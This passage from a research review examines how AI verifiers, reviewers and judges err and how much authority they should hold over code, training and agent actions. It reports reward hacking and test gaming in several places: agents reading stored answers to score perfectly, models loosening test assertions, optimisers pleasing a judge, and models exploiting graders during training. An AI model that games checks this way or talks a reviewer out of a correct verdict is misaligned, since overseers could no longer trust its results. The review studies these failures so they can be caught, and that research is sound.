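The error rates are probably a little too low, because Wang and colleagues assumed the two sets of tests were correct whenever they agreed, which was 93% of the time. They ran an attack to decide the cases where the tests disagreed.

It also matters who wrote the verifier, because a fail from an AI-written one often means the verifier is broken. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote verifiers for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted only 21% to 70% of valid solutions, while they rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. *Veritas* (2026) found the same imbalance on a set of command-line tasks, where most of the AI-written verifiers it compared rejected more than half of the reference solutions.

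### Whether an author can talk a reviewer round

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged each answer with one from another model. When the original answer was right, the models abandoned it 45% of the time on average after a rebuttal with full reasoning, and 76% of the time after a user simply asserted that the answer should be something else. When the models instead saw both answers side by side and had to pick one, they rejected the right one 31% of the time.

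These models are old, and newer ones may be harder to sway. They also gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so the rebuttals did some good. But an agent whose output has failed can argue its case, and the comparison suggests that a reviewer should see the failed test and the defence together in a fresh session. Another option is to hide the defence from the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions without seeing the agent's explanations. When Anthropic included those explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the model did worse at spotting actions that the user hadn't authorised.

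Repeated attempts are a problem even if nobody argues with the reviewer. If a reviewer overturns 10% of correct fail verdicts and its errors are independent, an author who submits ten defective outputs has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* argues that an occasionally wrong evaluator is fine until it has final authority over a process that can search for the evaluator's mistakes.

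This premise is largely true, but it doesn't settle the question, because an unreliable reviewer can still be more accurate than a bad test. The answer depends on how often the reviewer overturns correct fail verdicts. GPT-5.5's record on the Android driver alarms isn't encouraging, since it dismissed more than a quarter of the confirmed bugs.

### What a wrong fail costs

If a retry gets the output through, a wrong fail wastes a few minutes of computing. But retrying doesn't help when the test is wrong, unless the agent guesses what will pass. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents produced at least one secure solution to each of 183 tasks. On 33 of those tasks, the developers' tests rejected every secure solution, so an agent could have kept submitting secure code without ever passing.

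Delay can also be dangerous. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes soft stops, which a clinician can usually acknowledge and move past, from hard stops, which block an order. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a nearly hard stop meant to keep doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with a particular antibiotic. The stop delayed the antibiotic for patients who needed it, or led doctors to stop the warfarin by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early, although the review records no harmful outcome.

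For most software, a wrong pass probably does more harm than a delay. Where it doesn't, it is usually better to reduce the number of wrong fails, which doesn't require giving the reviewer any authority over the verdict.

### Fixing wrong fails without the reviewer's authority

If its output format allows it, a caution-only reviewer can report that a fail looks wrong. In the `get_annotation` case, it could point out that the test imports a name that appears nowhere in the task. The verdict would still be a fail, but whoever maintains the tests would know where to look.

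People often don't suspect the verifier. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that researchers found 28 defects in their own verifiers while building a set of programming tasks. At least 24 of the defects caused false failures, and the researchers had first blamed the model that wrote the code in 27 of the 28 cases. A reviewer's complaints about tests can also be wrong. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) mentions a judge that called a task's instructions insufficient because a test assumed that people are shorter than three metres.

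OpenAI's second audit gives some idea of how useful models are for finding broken tasks. A filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and investigator agents then read the code, ran the tests and studied failed attempts. This process identified 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by five engineers per task identified 249. A researcher made the final decision on the agents' findings, so the agents' own precision is unknown.

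Once somebody has confirmed that a test is wrong, the best remedy is to repair it, because the repaired test can be rerun on every output it ever rejected, while overturning a fail corrects only one verdict. The gain can be large. Wang and colleagues' tests, which check that the attack fails rather than how the code stops it, cut wrong fails by 83% without reducing recall.

A repair can also covertly overturn a verdict if whoever produced the failing output can loosen the test. Some of the models that fixed compiler bugs did something similar by loosening assertions. Wang and colleagues guard against this by running each set of tests on a known vulnerable version of the code and a known fixed one, and requiring at least one test to fail on the first and pass on the second. Running a verifier on even one known good solution would catch many bad verifiers. In the records that Yin and colleagues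 analysed, 88% to 96% of wrong fails came from verifiers that rejected everything. The models had tested their verifiers, but either never confirmed that a correct solution passed or tried only solutions that shared their mistaken assumptions.

Another remedy is to return an undecided verdict when a test never reaches the behaviour it was meant to check. Wang and colleagues don't count import errors, missing dependencies or failed connections as evidence of a security hole. Under that rule, the crash over `get_annotation` would leave a solution undecided instead of failing it. The solution still wouldn't pass, since broken code can crash on import too, and somebody would have to decide what to do with it.

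The last remedy is to let the reviewer appeal to a person. In the invented example, the reviewer would dispute 28 of the 200 fails. At $50 a check, reviewing these appeals would cost $1,400 and recover nine sound outputs, or about $156 each. A person who approved every appeal without checking would also release the 19 defective outputs.

That second outcome is a risk. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for keeping AI applications accountable, cites repeated warnings that human review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's model blocked 89%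 of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. In the company's usage data, users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests that people pay more attention to bigger questions. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but it still seems sensible to send people a few appeals with the evidence attached rather than a stream of yes-or-no prompts.

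### When a veto is worth having

Letting a reviewer turn a pass into a fail is a separate question, because such a veto can't create a wrong pass. Reviewer A's veto would stop 24 defective outputs and 38 sound ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong pass does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrong fail, which is a fairly easy condition to meet. But if A only raised cautions, a person could check all 62 flagged outputs for $3,100, stop the defective ones and release the rest. A veto therefore adds little besides wrong fails when someone reads the cautions before the output is used.

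A stricter reviewer with a veto would block many sound outputs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, when six models had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct. A veto at that rate would block about 154 of the 760 sound outputs that pass in the invented example.

A veto makes most sense for an output that takes effect at once and can't be undone, such as a command that deletes a database, because a warning would arrive too late. Anthropic's auto mode is one such veto. It blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from ordinary use, and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about five of every six blocks would be mistakes. But a mistaken block usually leads to only one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and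 tries another approach. At those rates, the veto is worthwhile if a dangerous action does more harm than about five retries. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person, or the system stops if nobody is there.

Code changes are easier to undo, and companies that let a reviewer block them tend to limit when it can. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a reviewer that blocks a change only for a critical finding or a risk to live systems. It still approves an otherwise clean change that has a single warning. A person can force an approval by commenting "break glass", much as some hard stops in hospitals let a doctor proceed after consulting a pharmacist.

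Cloudflare also phases in the veto one standard at a time. Reimann writes in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that breaches of a newly approved standard only produce advice. Once the standard is marked as enforced, a breach of one of its compulsory requirements can block the change. The reviewer has flagged close to 230,000 breaches and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, or 7%. Reimann doesn't say how many of those were mistakes. The advisory period would be a good time to find out, because people can count the false warnings before any of them can wrongly block a change.

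### The same reviews under two rules

Most comparisons of reviewers with different powers also change the model or the prompt. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, changed only the authority. One agent chose among seven options, and a reviewer read its proposal and filled in a form. The form recorded whether the proposal broke a binding constraint, which option the reviewer recommended, and the figures behind both judgments. Ali then applied two rules to the same forms:

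- Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation replaces the proposal whenever a program can read the form.
- Under the evidence gate, it does so only if a program confirms from the task data that the proposal breaks the constraint and the recommended option doesn't.

In the spatial tasks, the options were policies, and seven imaginary people each had a preferred position. The chosen policy had to be within a set distance of one protected person's position, and the best such policy had the smallest total weighted distance to all seven people. In the portfolio tasks, the options were sets of public projects that had to fit a budget and cover enough of a protected group, and the best set had the greatest benefit.

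There were 96 tasks of each type. For each task, the reviewer saw three proposals: the best option, one that broke the constraint, and one that met the constraint but wasn't the best. The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, both small open models. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the final choice was the best option under the gate than under broad authority.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposals | Violations | Compliant but suboptimal |
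|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

On the spatial tasks, broad authority let each reviewer spoil 85 of the 96 correct proposals, while the gate let them spoil none. On the portfolio tasks, broad authority was often useful, because the reviewers were good at improving proposals that met the constraint but weren't the best.

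The directions of two of these effects follow from the rules alone. The gate never changes a proposal that meets the constraint, so it can't spoil a correct proposal or improve a suboptimal one. The experiment measured the sizes of those effects. It also found that the reviewer's mistakes in filling in the form caused the gate to block almost no good repairs.

The size of these effects depends a lot on the task. In an earlier, easier version of the spatial tasks, where only one option met the constraint, broad authority made just eight of 96 correct proposals wrong with Qwen and five with Mistral.

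### Which rule wins

Whether the gate beats broad authority depends on how common each kind of proposal is:

Δ = π_C δ_C + π_V δ_V + π_U δ_U

Here π_C, π_V and π_U are the shares of proposals that are correct, in violation, and compliant but suboptimal. Each δ is the gate's advantage on the corresponding kind of proposal, as in the table. If the three kinds were equally common in the portfolio tasks, the gate would gain 2.1 points with Qwen and lose 15.6 with Mistral. If there were no violations, the gate would produce a net gain with Qwen if more than 46% of proposals were correct, and with Mistral if more than 68% were.

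Ali also had each model write proposals for the spatial tasks, and a separate run of the same model then reviewed them. Qwen's 96 proposals included 8 correct ones and 14 violations, and Mistral's included 4 correct ones and 3 violations. In nearly all the others, the model met the constraint but chose whatever suited the protected person best, ignoring everyone else.

| Final choices that were the best option, of 96 | Qwen | Mistral |
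|---|---|---|
| No review | 8 | 4 |
| Broad authority | 3 | 6 |
| Evidence gate | 9 | 4 |

With these proposals, the formula predicts that the gate will gain 5.8 points with Qwen and lose 2.1 with Mistral. It actually gained 6.3 and lost 2.1. Broad authority made Qwen's choices worse than no review, with two proposals corrected and seven spoiled. But the gate beat no review by only one task, and none of these models was any good at the problem.

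### Letting the reviewer leave a proposal alone

The original form always asked for a recommendation. The reviewer could recommend the existing proposal, but the form may have encouraged it to suggest something else. Ali therefore ran another version on 48 of the spatial tasks that made the reviewer choose between retaining the proposal, replacing it and escalating the case. Under broad authority, only "replace" changed anything.

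| Outcome under broad authority | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals spoiled | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Violations replaced with a compliant option | 27 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Suboptimal proposals replaced with the best option | 0 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Suboptimal proposals replaced with a violation | 0 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

Qwen became very cautious and kept even 19 of the 48 violations. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals. The gate would have stopped those replacements and the five new violations, but it would also have blocked the 30 improvements. The new form also changed what the reviewers wrote, so the difference from the first version isn't due only to authority.

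Neither model chose to escalate. This is a problem for a system that relies on the reviewer to decide when a person should look, though a stronger model might do better. Both models ran in a compressed form, and Qwen's reasoning mode was off, so the rates at which they spoiled correct work are weak evidence about today's best reviewers.

### Between a caution and a free hand

Under the gate, a reviewer has less power than it would with broad authority but more than in the caution-only role, because it can still replace a proposal. A caution-only reviewer would have left the models' own proposals unchanged, with eight and four correct, until somebody acted on its cautions.

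The gate lets the reviewer change a proposal only when a program confirms that the proposal violates a constraint. That program could have failed the proposal without a reviewer, so the reviewer contributes the repair. In Ali's tasks, a program could have found the best option too. The gate is more useful where a repair is hard to find but easy to check. If the constraint leaves something out, the gate will keep the reviewer from changing some proposals that should be changed.

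A system can also require proof before it lifts a fail, as EVIDENT does with alarms about kernel drivers. This is harder for the `get_annotation` fail. A program can confirm that the test imports a name the task never mentions, but this doesn't prove the rejected solution works. Lifting the fail would still require a better test or a person.

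## Reviewers in training and optimisation loops

When a checker's results are used to adjust a system, the system's outputs shift towards what the checker scores highly. An optimisation loop such as PROCTOR's keeps the edits to an AI agent's prompt that raise the agent's score. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the score comes from a reviewer with a consistent bias, both methods tend to produce outputs that exploit it.

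Signal measured on a fixed set of outputs may therefore not last. In the invented example, reviewer A missed 16 of the 40 wrong passes. Suppose those 16 defects are of one kind, and repeated adjustment makes that kind ten times as frequent. An unchanged A would then catch 24 of 184 wrong passes, and its catch rate would fall from 60% to 13%.

### Errors a model can learn to cause

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of checkers that make mistakes, mostly during reinforcement learning. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can learn to cause its errors.

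Random errors mostly just weaken the training signal. Its strength is

J = 1 − a − b

where a is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and b is the share of right answers that it rejects. If a is 10% and b is 20%, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one earns 0.1. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. In one experiment from the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still went from solving 5% of a set of maths problems to solving 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed when they reversed 30%.

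An error that the model can trigger at will is much worse. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, also from the review, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The trained model solved under 1% of the problems, compared with 86% when trained with an accurate checker. Fixed rules have this weakness too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that models learn to satisfy a verifier instead of the task when the verifier checks less than the task requires.

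A reviewer's accuracy can also change when the outputs change. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. In another, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria, and the undeserved share of newly awarded credit rose from 39% to 65% during training, a trend that did not appear with a strong judge. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training, and that simulated monitors with random errors matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

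### Pleasing the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes months of running optimisation loops at work, mostly on legal documents. One judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation used the judge's preferred terms. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent had become no better at finding defects.

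The same thing could happen to a reviewer that only raises cautions. If an agent keeps revising its work until the reviewer has nothing left to flag, it may be fixing defects or learning what the reviewer doesn't notice. The reviewer's verdicts remain as reliable as before, but a clean review is weaker evidence that the work is sound. PROCTOR has a milder version of this problem. Its Optimizer gets up to three attempts to revise a rejected edit and retains the Teacher's objections, so an edit accepted on the third attempt might suit the Teacher better without being a better edit.

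The team also tried to make a judge more accurate. The judge scored 54 code directories from 1 to 5, and the team measured how often its scores exactly matched reference scores and how far off they were on average.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
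| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for event subscriptions left open | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rubric changes brought no progress. The team then had the judge write its rationale before its score, without changing the rubric, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Mahmud's results on chip designs also suggest that this order helps. But the team's gain is five directories compared with the previous round and only three compared with the original prompt. Repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case, though the team didn't study this variation properly.

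The reference scores are also weak. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. When the team tuned the judge on a subset of 15, the judge matched the human scores 80% of the time. If these were the 15 directories the engineers scored, as seems likely, the judge matched the model's labels on only about 16 of the other 39. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting, but some of it may come from errors in the model's labels.

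### When the fixed machinery is wrong

Ordinary programs caused some of the worst failures. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote replies without scores, and the program that read them silently filled in a 3 for every score. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop therefore chose the placeholder rubric, but a person caught the mistake.

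In another case, a program that loaded human labels marked a contract clause as acceptable whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the clause's record. An agent correctly flagged an agreement that lacked required tax clauses, but this was scored as a false alarm because the label was wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The judge had applied the label correctly, and a better judge wouldn't have helped unless it could check whether the label was right.

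A fixed rule for checking quotations also rejected correct work. It compared the agent's quotation with a person's and required the words they shared to make up at least 50% of the words found in either. If the person had highlighted a 40-word passage and the agent quoted only the 18 words of it that mattered, the agent's quotation would score 45% and fail.

Some agents cheated outright, as in EvilGenie. In early runs they found stored answers and scored 47 out of 47, while the same agent without file access scored 32. The team noticed because one badly written case had an answer that no honest agent would give. It now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

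In about fifty iterations across ten suites, PROCTOR's fixed gates logged 13 rejections or reversions:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many examples | 2 |
| Rubric replaced with a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The six reversions are the best evidence for the gates, because the Teacher had approved all six edits, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The other rejections are weaker evidence. The two for too many examples seem to have happened because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the gate allowed one. The count also includes the placeholder, even though the automatic selection had promoted it. The log covers only the fixed gates, so we can't tell from it whether the Teacher's own objections added signal.

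Most of the suites had fewer than 20 cases. On the largest, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 cases set aside for testing. The paper presents this as its one defensible sign that an improvement generalised, but the 10.5-point rise amounts to only two cases.

### Rules for training and a judge for repair

Le and colleagues use their security verifier differently in training and in repair. One model writes scripts that attack the code under review, without specifying what should happen. A program discards scripts that fake an attack, and a sandbox runs the rest and records what the code does. A crash check and 21 fixed detectors then search that record for signs of a security violation.

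During repair, undecided records go to a model judge, because leaving them unresolved would waste one of the five rounds. Reinforcement learning uses no judge. Code is penalised only when a fixed rule recognises an event, and an undecided case earns the same security reward as secure code. Le and colleagues worry that repeatedly penalising sound code would teach the model to write overcautious programs that do less.

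The drawback is that code the attacks never properly test also gets the full security reward. A model could in principle learn to write such code and so exploit this error in the reward. Half of the total reward comes from ordinary tests of whether the code works, which should limit the damage.

On attacks with known outcomes, the judge adds a little signal. The rules alone were right 97.5% of the time, and adding GPT-5-mini as the judge for undecided cases raised this to 98.7%. Missed violations fell from 2.6% to 0.2%, while false alarms rose slightly, from 2.3% to 2.7%.

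Le and colleagues also compared four sources of feedback for repairing code on 119 tasks. After five rounds, they measured how many more programs passed each source's own security check, and how many more passed hidden tests of both function and security.

| Source of feedback | Gain by its own measure | Gain on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues' full verifier | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
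| CodeQL, a static analyser | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Model judge reading source code | 16.0 points | 0 points |
| Tests written by the attacking model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The judge approved many more programs, but the programs did no better on the hidden tests. The coding model may have learned to satisfy the judge, or the judge may have been too inaccurate to help. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 was right 61% of the time when it read source code and 88% when it read records of what the code did. The full verifier also used a model judge for undecided cases, so these results aren't evidence against every use of a judge during repair.

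They used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with six security rewards. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks on which the code both worked and was secure. Combined rewards are simple averages.

| Security reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser (REAL) | 38.8 | 57.1 |
| Trained model that scores code (SecCodePRM) | 29.5 | 54.5 |
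| Static analyser and trained model | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| Le and colleagues' fixed rules | 49.3 | 68.7 |
| Fixed rules and static analyser | 57.3 | 70.9 |
| Fixed rules and trained model | 52.0 | 77.3 |

Although the static analyser also applies fixed, deterministic rules, its reward for the smaller model kept rising while held-out performance eventually fell. The trained model did worst on its own, but adding its scores to Le and colleagues' rules improved the larger model's result by 8.6 points. This is fairly direct evidence that a model-based check can add signal during training, though it had to influence the reward to do so. None of the six rewards included the judge used in repair, so the experiment doesn't show whether leaving it out helped.

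### Choosing training data

Filtering training data puts less pressure on a checker, because the checker chooses among finished solutions and nobody revises them to gain its approval. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on code selected by different checkers. One filter kept solutions that passed a basic set of AI-written tests. Another used tests of unusual cases, which improved the trained model's score by about 3 points. They also had GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick a solution it considered correct, without running any code. Models trained on these judges' picks did about as well as those trained with the tests of unusual cases, and better than those trained with the basic tests.

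Only about a third of the judges' selections overlapped with those of the stricter tests. Gureja and colleagues take this as a sign that judges capture something extra, but low overlap doesn't show that, because two filters can pick different correct solutions to the same problem. Training on solutions that both filters accepted, or that only one accepted, would test this claim better.

The AI-written tests were a weak baseline. Programmers who examined the basic tests for 300 solutions rated only 21% of the test sets correct and complete. Of the solutions that failed these tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. Accepting solutions that passed only 60–80% of their tests generally produced better models than requiring 100%. But correctness still mattered. On the same problems, training on solutions that passed gave results 3 points better than training on ones that failed.

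These experiments used a single round of selection, with no reinforcement learning. If the trained model wrote the next batch of solutions and the same judge filtered them again, the judge's biases could build up.

### Grading maths answers during training

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that when rule-based programs graded maths answers, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected an average of 14% of right answers. For example, a program may not recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. The programs rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, which solved problems whose answers can be written in more ways.

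Huang and colleagues then added a small model that rechecked the answers the program had failed and could pass them. Training Qwen2.5-7B with this hybrid gave an average score of 57.3 on six maths tests, compared with 55.0 for the program alone, and took about 26% longer.

Next they trained the small model to be a better grader. On a fixed set of answers that the program had failed, the share of right answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. But when Qwen2.5-7B was trained with this grader, it learned to exploit it. After about 450 training steps, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's independent grades fell. Even the best version of Qwen2.5-7B from that run scored only 55.6, so the grader that was more accurate on fixed answers gave worse results in training.

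A different grader, which gives its verdict without written reasoning, stayed close to GPT-4o's judgments throughout training. Huang and colleagues think written reasoning gives the model being trained more to influence. This complicates the advice to have a judge explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. Explaining first improved judgments of fixed outputs in PROCTOR and in Mahmud's tests, but it may make a small judge easier to exploit in training. Only a few graders, all small, have been compared this way.

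Newer work makes a stronger case for model graders when the answers are complicated. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) studied problems whose answers are objects such as matrices or piecewise functions. The researchers collected cases where a rule-based grader and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and kept 168 on which two people gave the same verdict. The people sided with o3 in 94% of them. The figures imply that the rule-based grader accepted at least 83 wrong answers. They don't show how common such errors are, because the researchers deliberately sampled equally from cases where only o3 accepted the answer and cases where only the rule-based grader did.

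Training on these problems worked best with a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the grader. The same model had produced the answer key by majority vote, so the key and the grader could share mistakes. But shared mistakes can't easily explain why the trained models also improved on separate tests with numerical and multiple-choice answers.

It is less clear how accurate a grader has to be. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which graders that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. They also report that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so these thresholds may not apply to other model families.

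### Keeping a reviewer's scores within bounds

A hybrid reward can also let the verifier separate passes from fails and use a model only to rank answers within each group. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, call their version HERO. A reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, gives each answer a score s. HERO then rescales the scores separately for the two verdicts:

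Fail: reward = −α + 2α × (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Pass: reward = 1 − β + 2β × (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Here "lowest" and "highest" are the extreme scores among answers to the same question with the same verdict. (The full formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The constants α and β set how far the reward model can move a reward, and Tao and colleagues used 0.05 or 0.1 for both. With 0.1, five invented answers would get these rewards:

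| Answer | Verdict | Reward model's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | −2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | Fail | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Fail | 4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Pass | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | Pass | 3 | 1.1 |

The reward model gives answer 3 the highest score, but the answer failed, so its reward is much lower than that of either passing answer. As long as α and β add up to less than 1, a failing answer can't receive a higher reward than a passing one, whatever the reward model's scores. HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely, but this doesn't change the order of the answers to any one question.

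Unlike a caution, a HERO score changes what the model learns even if nobody acts on it and the verdict stays the same. This effect is clearest when all the answers to a question fail. The verifier alone would give them equal rewards, so the model would learn nothing from the question, whereas HERO trains the model towards whichever failed answer the reward model scores highest.

A small α doesn't necessarily make that influence small. Tao and colleagues trained with GRPO, which in its standard version subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the group contained only the three failed answers, this would turn −0.1, 0 and 0.1 into about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and α = 0.05 would give the same result. The bounds keep passes scored above fails, but when every answer in a group gets the same verdict, the reward model can have its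 full effect on training even with a small α.

In the experiments, the arrangement worked well. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B after training on problems that a program can easily grade.

| Reward | Tests that are easy to grade | Tests that are hard to grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

The bounds seem to matter, since the best simple weighted average of the two rewards scored 58.7 on the easy-to-grade tests, almost the same as the verifier alone. When training used only the reward model and harder-to-grade problems, accuracy on one maths test fell from about 75% to almost zero within 100 steps while the reward kept rising. Gains on a second, weaker model were smaller. GPT models graded the harder-to-grade tests, so those scores also depend on model-based judgement.

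Ranking the failed answers helped more than ranking the passed ones. One reason may be that many of the failed answers were correct. On a set of 750 answers to hard-to-grade problems, one version of the verifier accepted 68% of the correct answers and another accepted only 39%. HERO can rank a wrongly failed answer above the other failed answers, but can't give it the reward of a passed one.

A reviewer can also help training by measuring how often the verifier is wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of the answers a verifier rejects to a small model. The method uses the model's verdicts to estimate how often the verifier rejects right answers, and adjusts training for that rate. When researchers made a verifier reject right answers because of their format, the adjustment raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With naturally occurring errors, the gain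 was only 1.2 to 2.8 points, and the method failed when the answer key contained the model's own mistakes.
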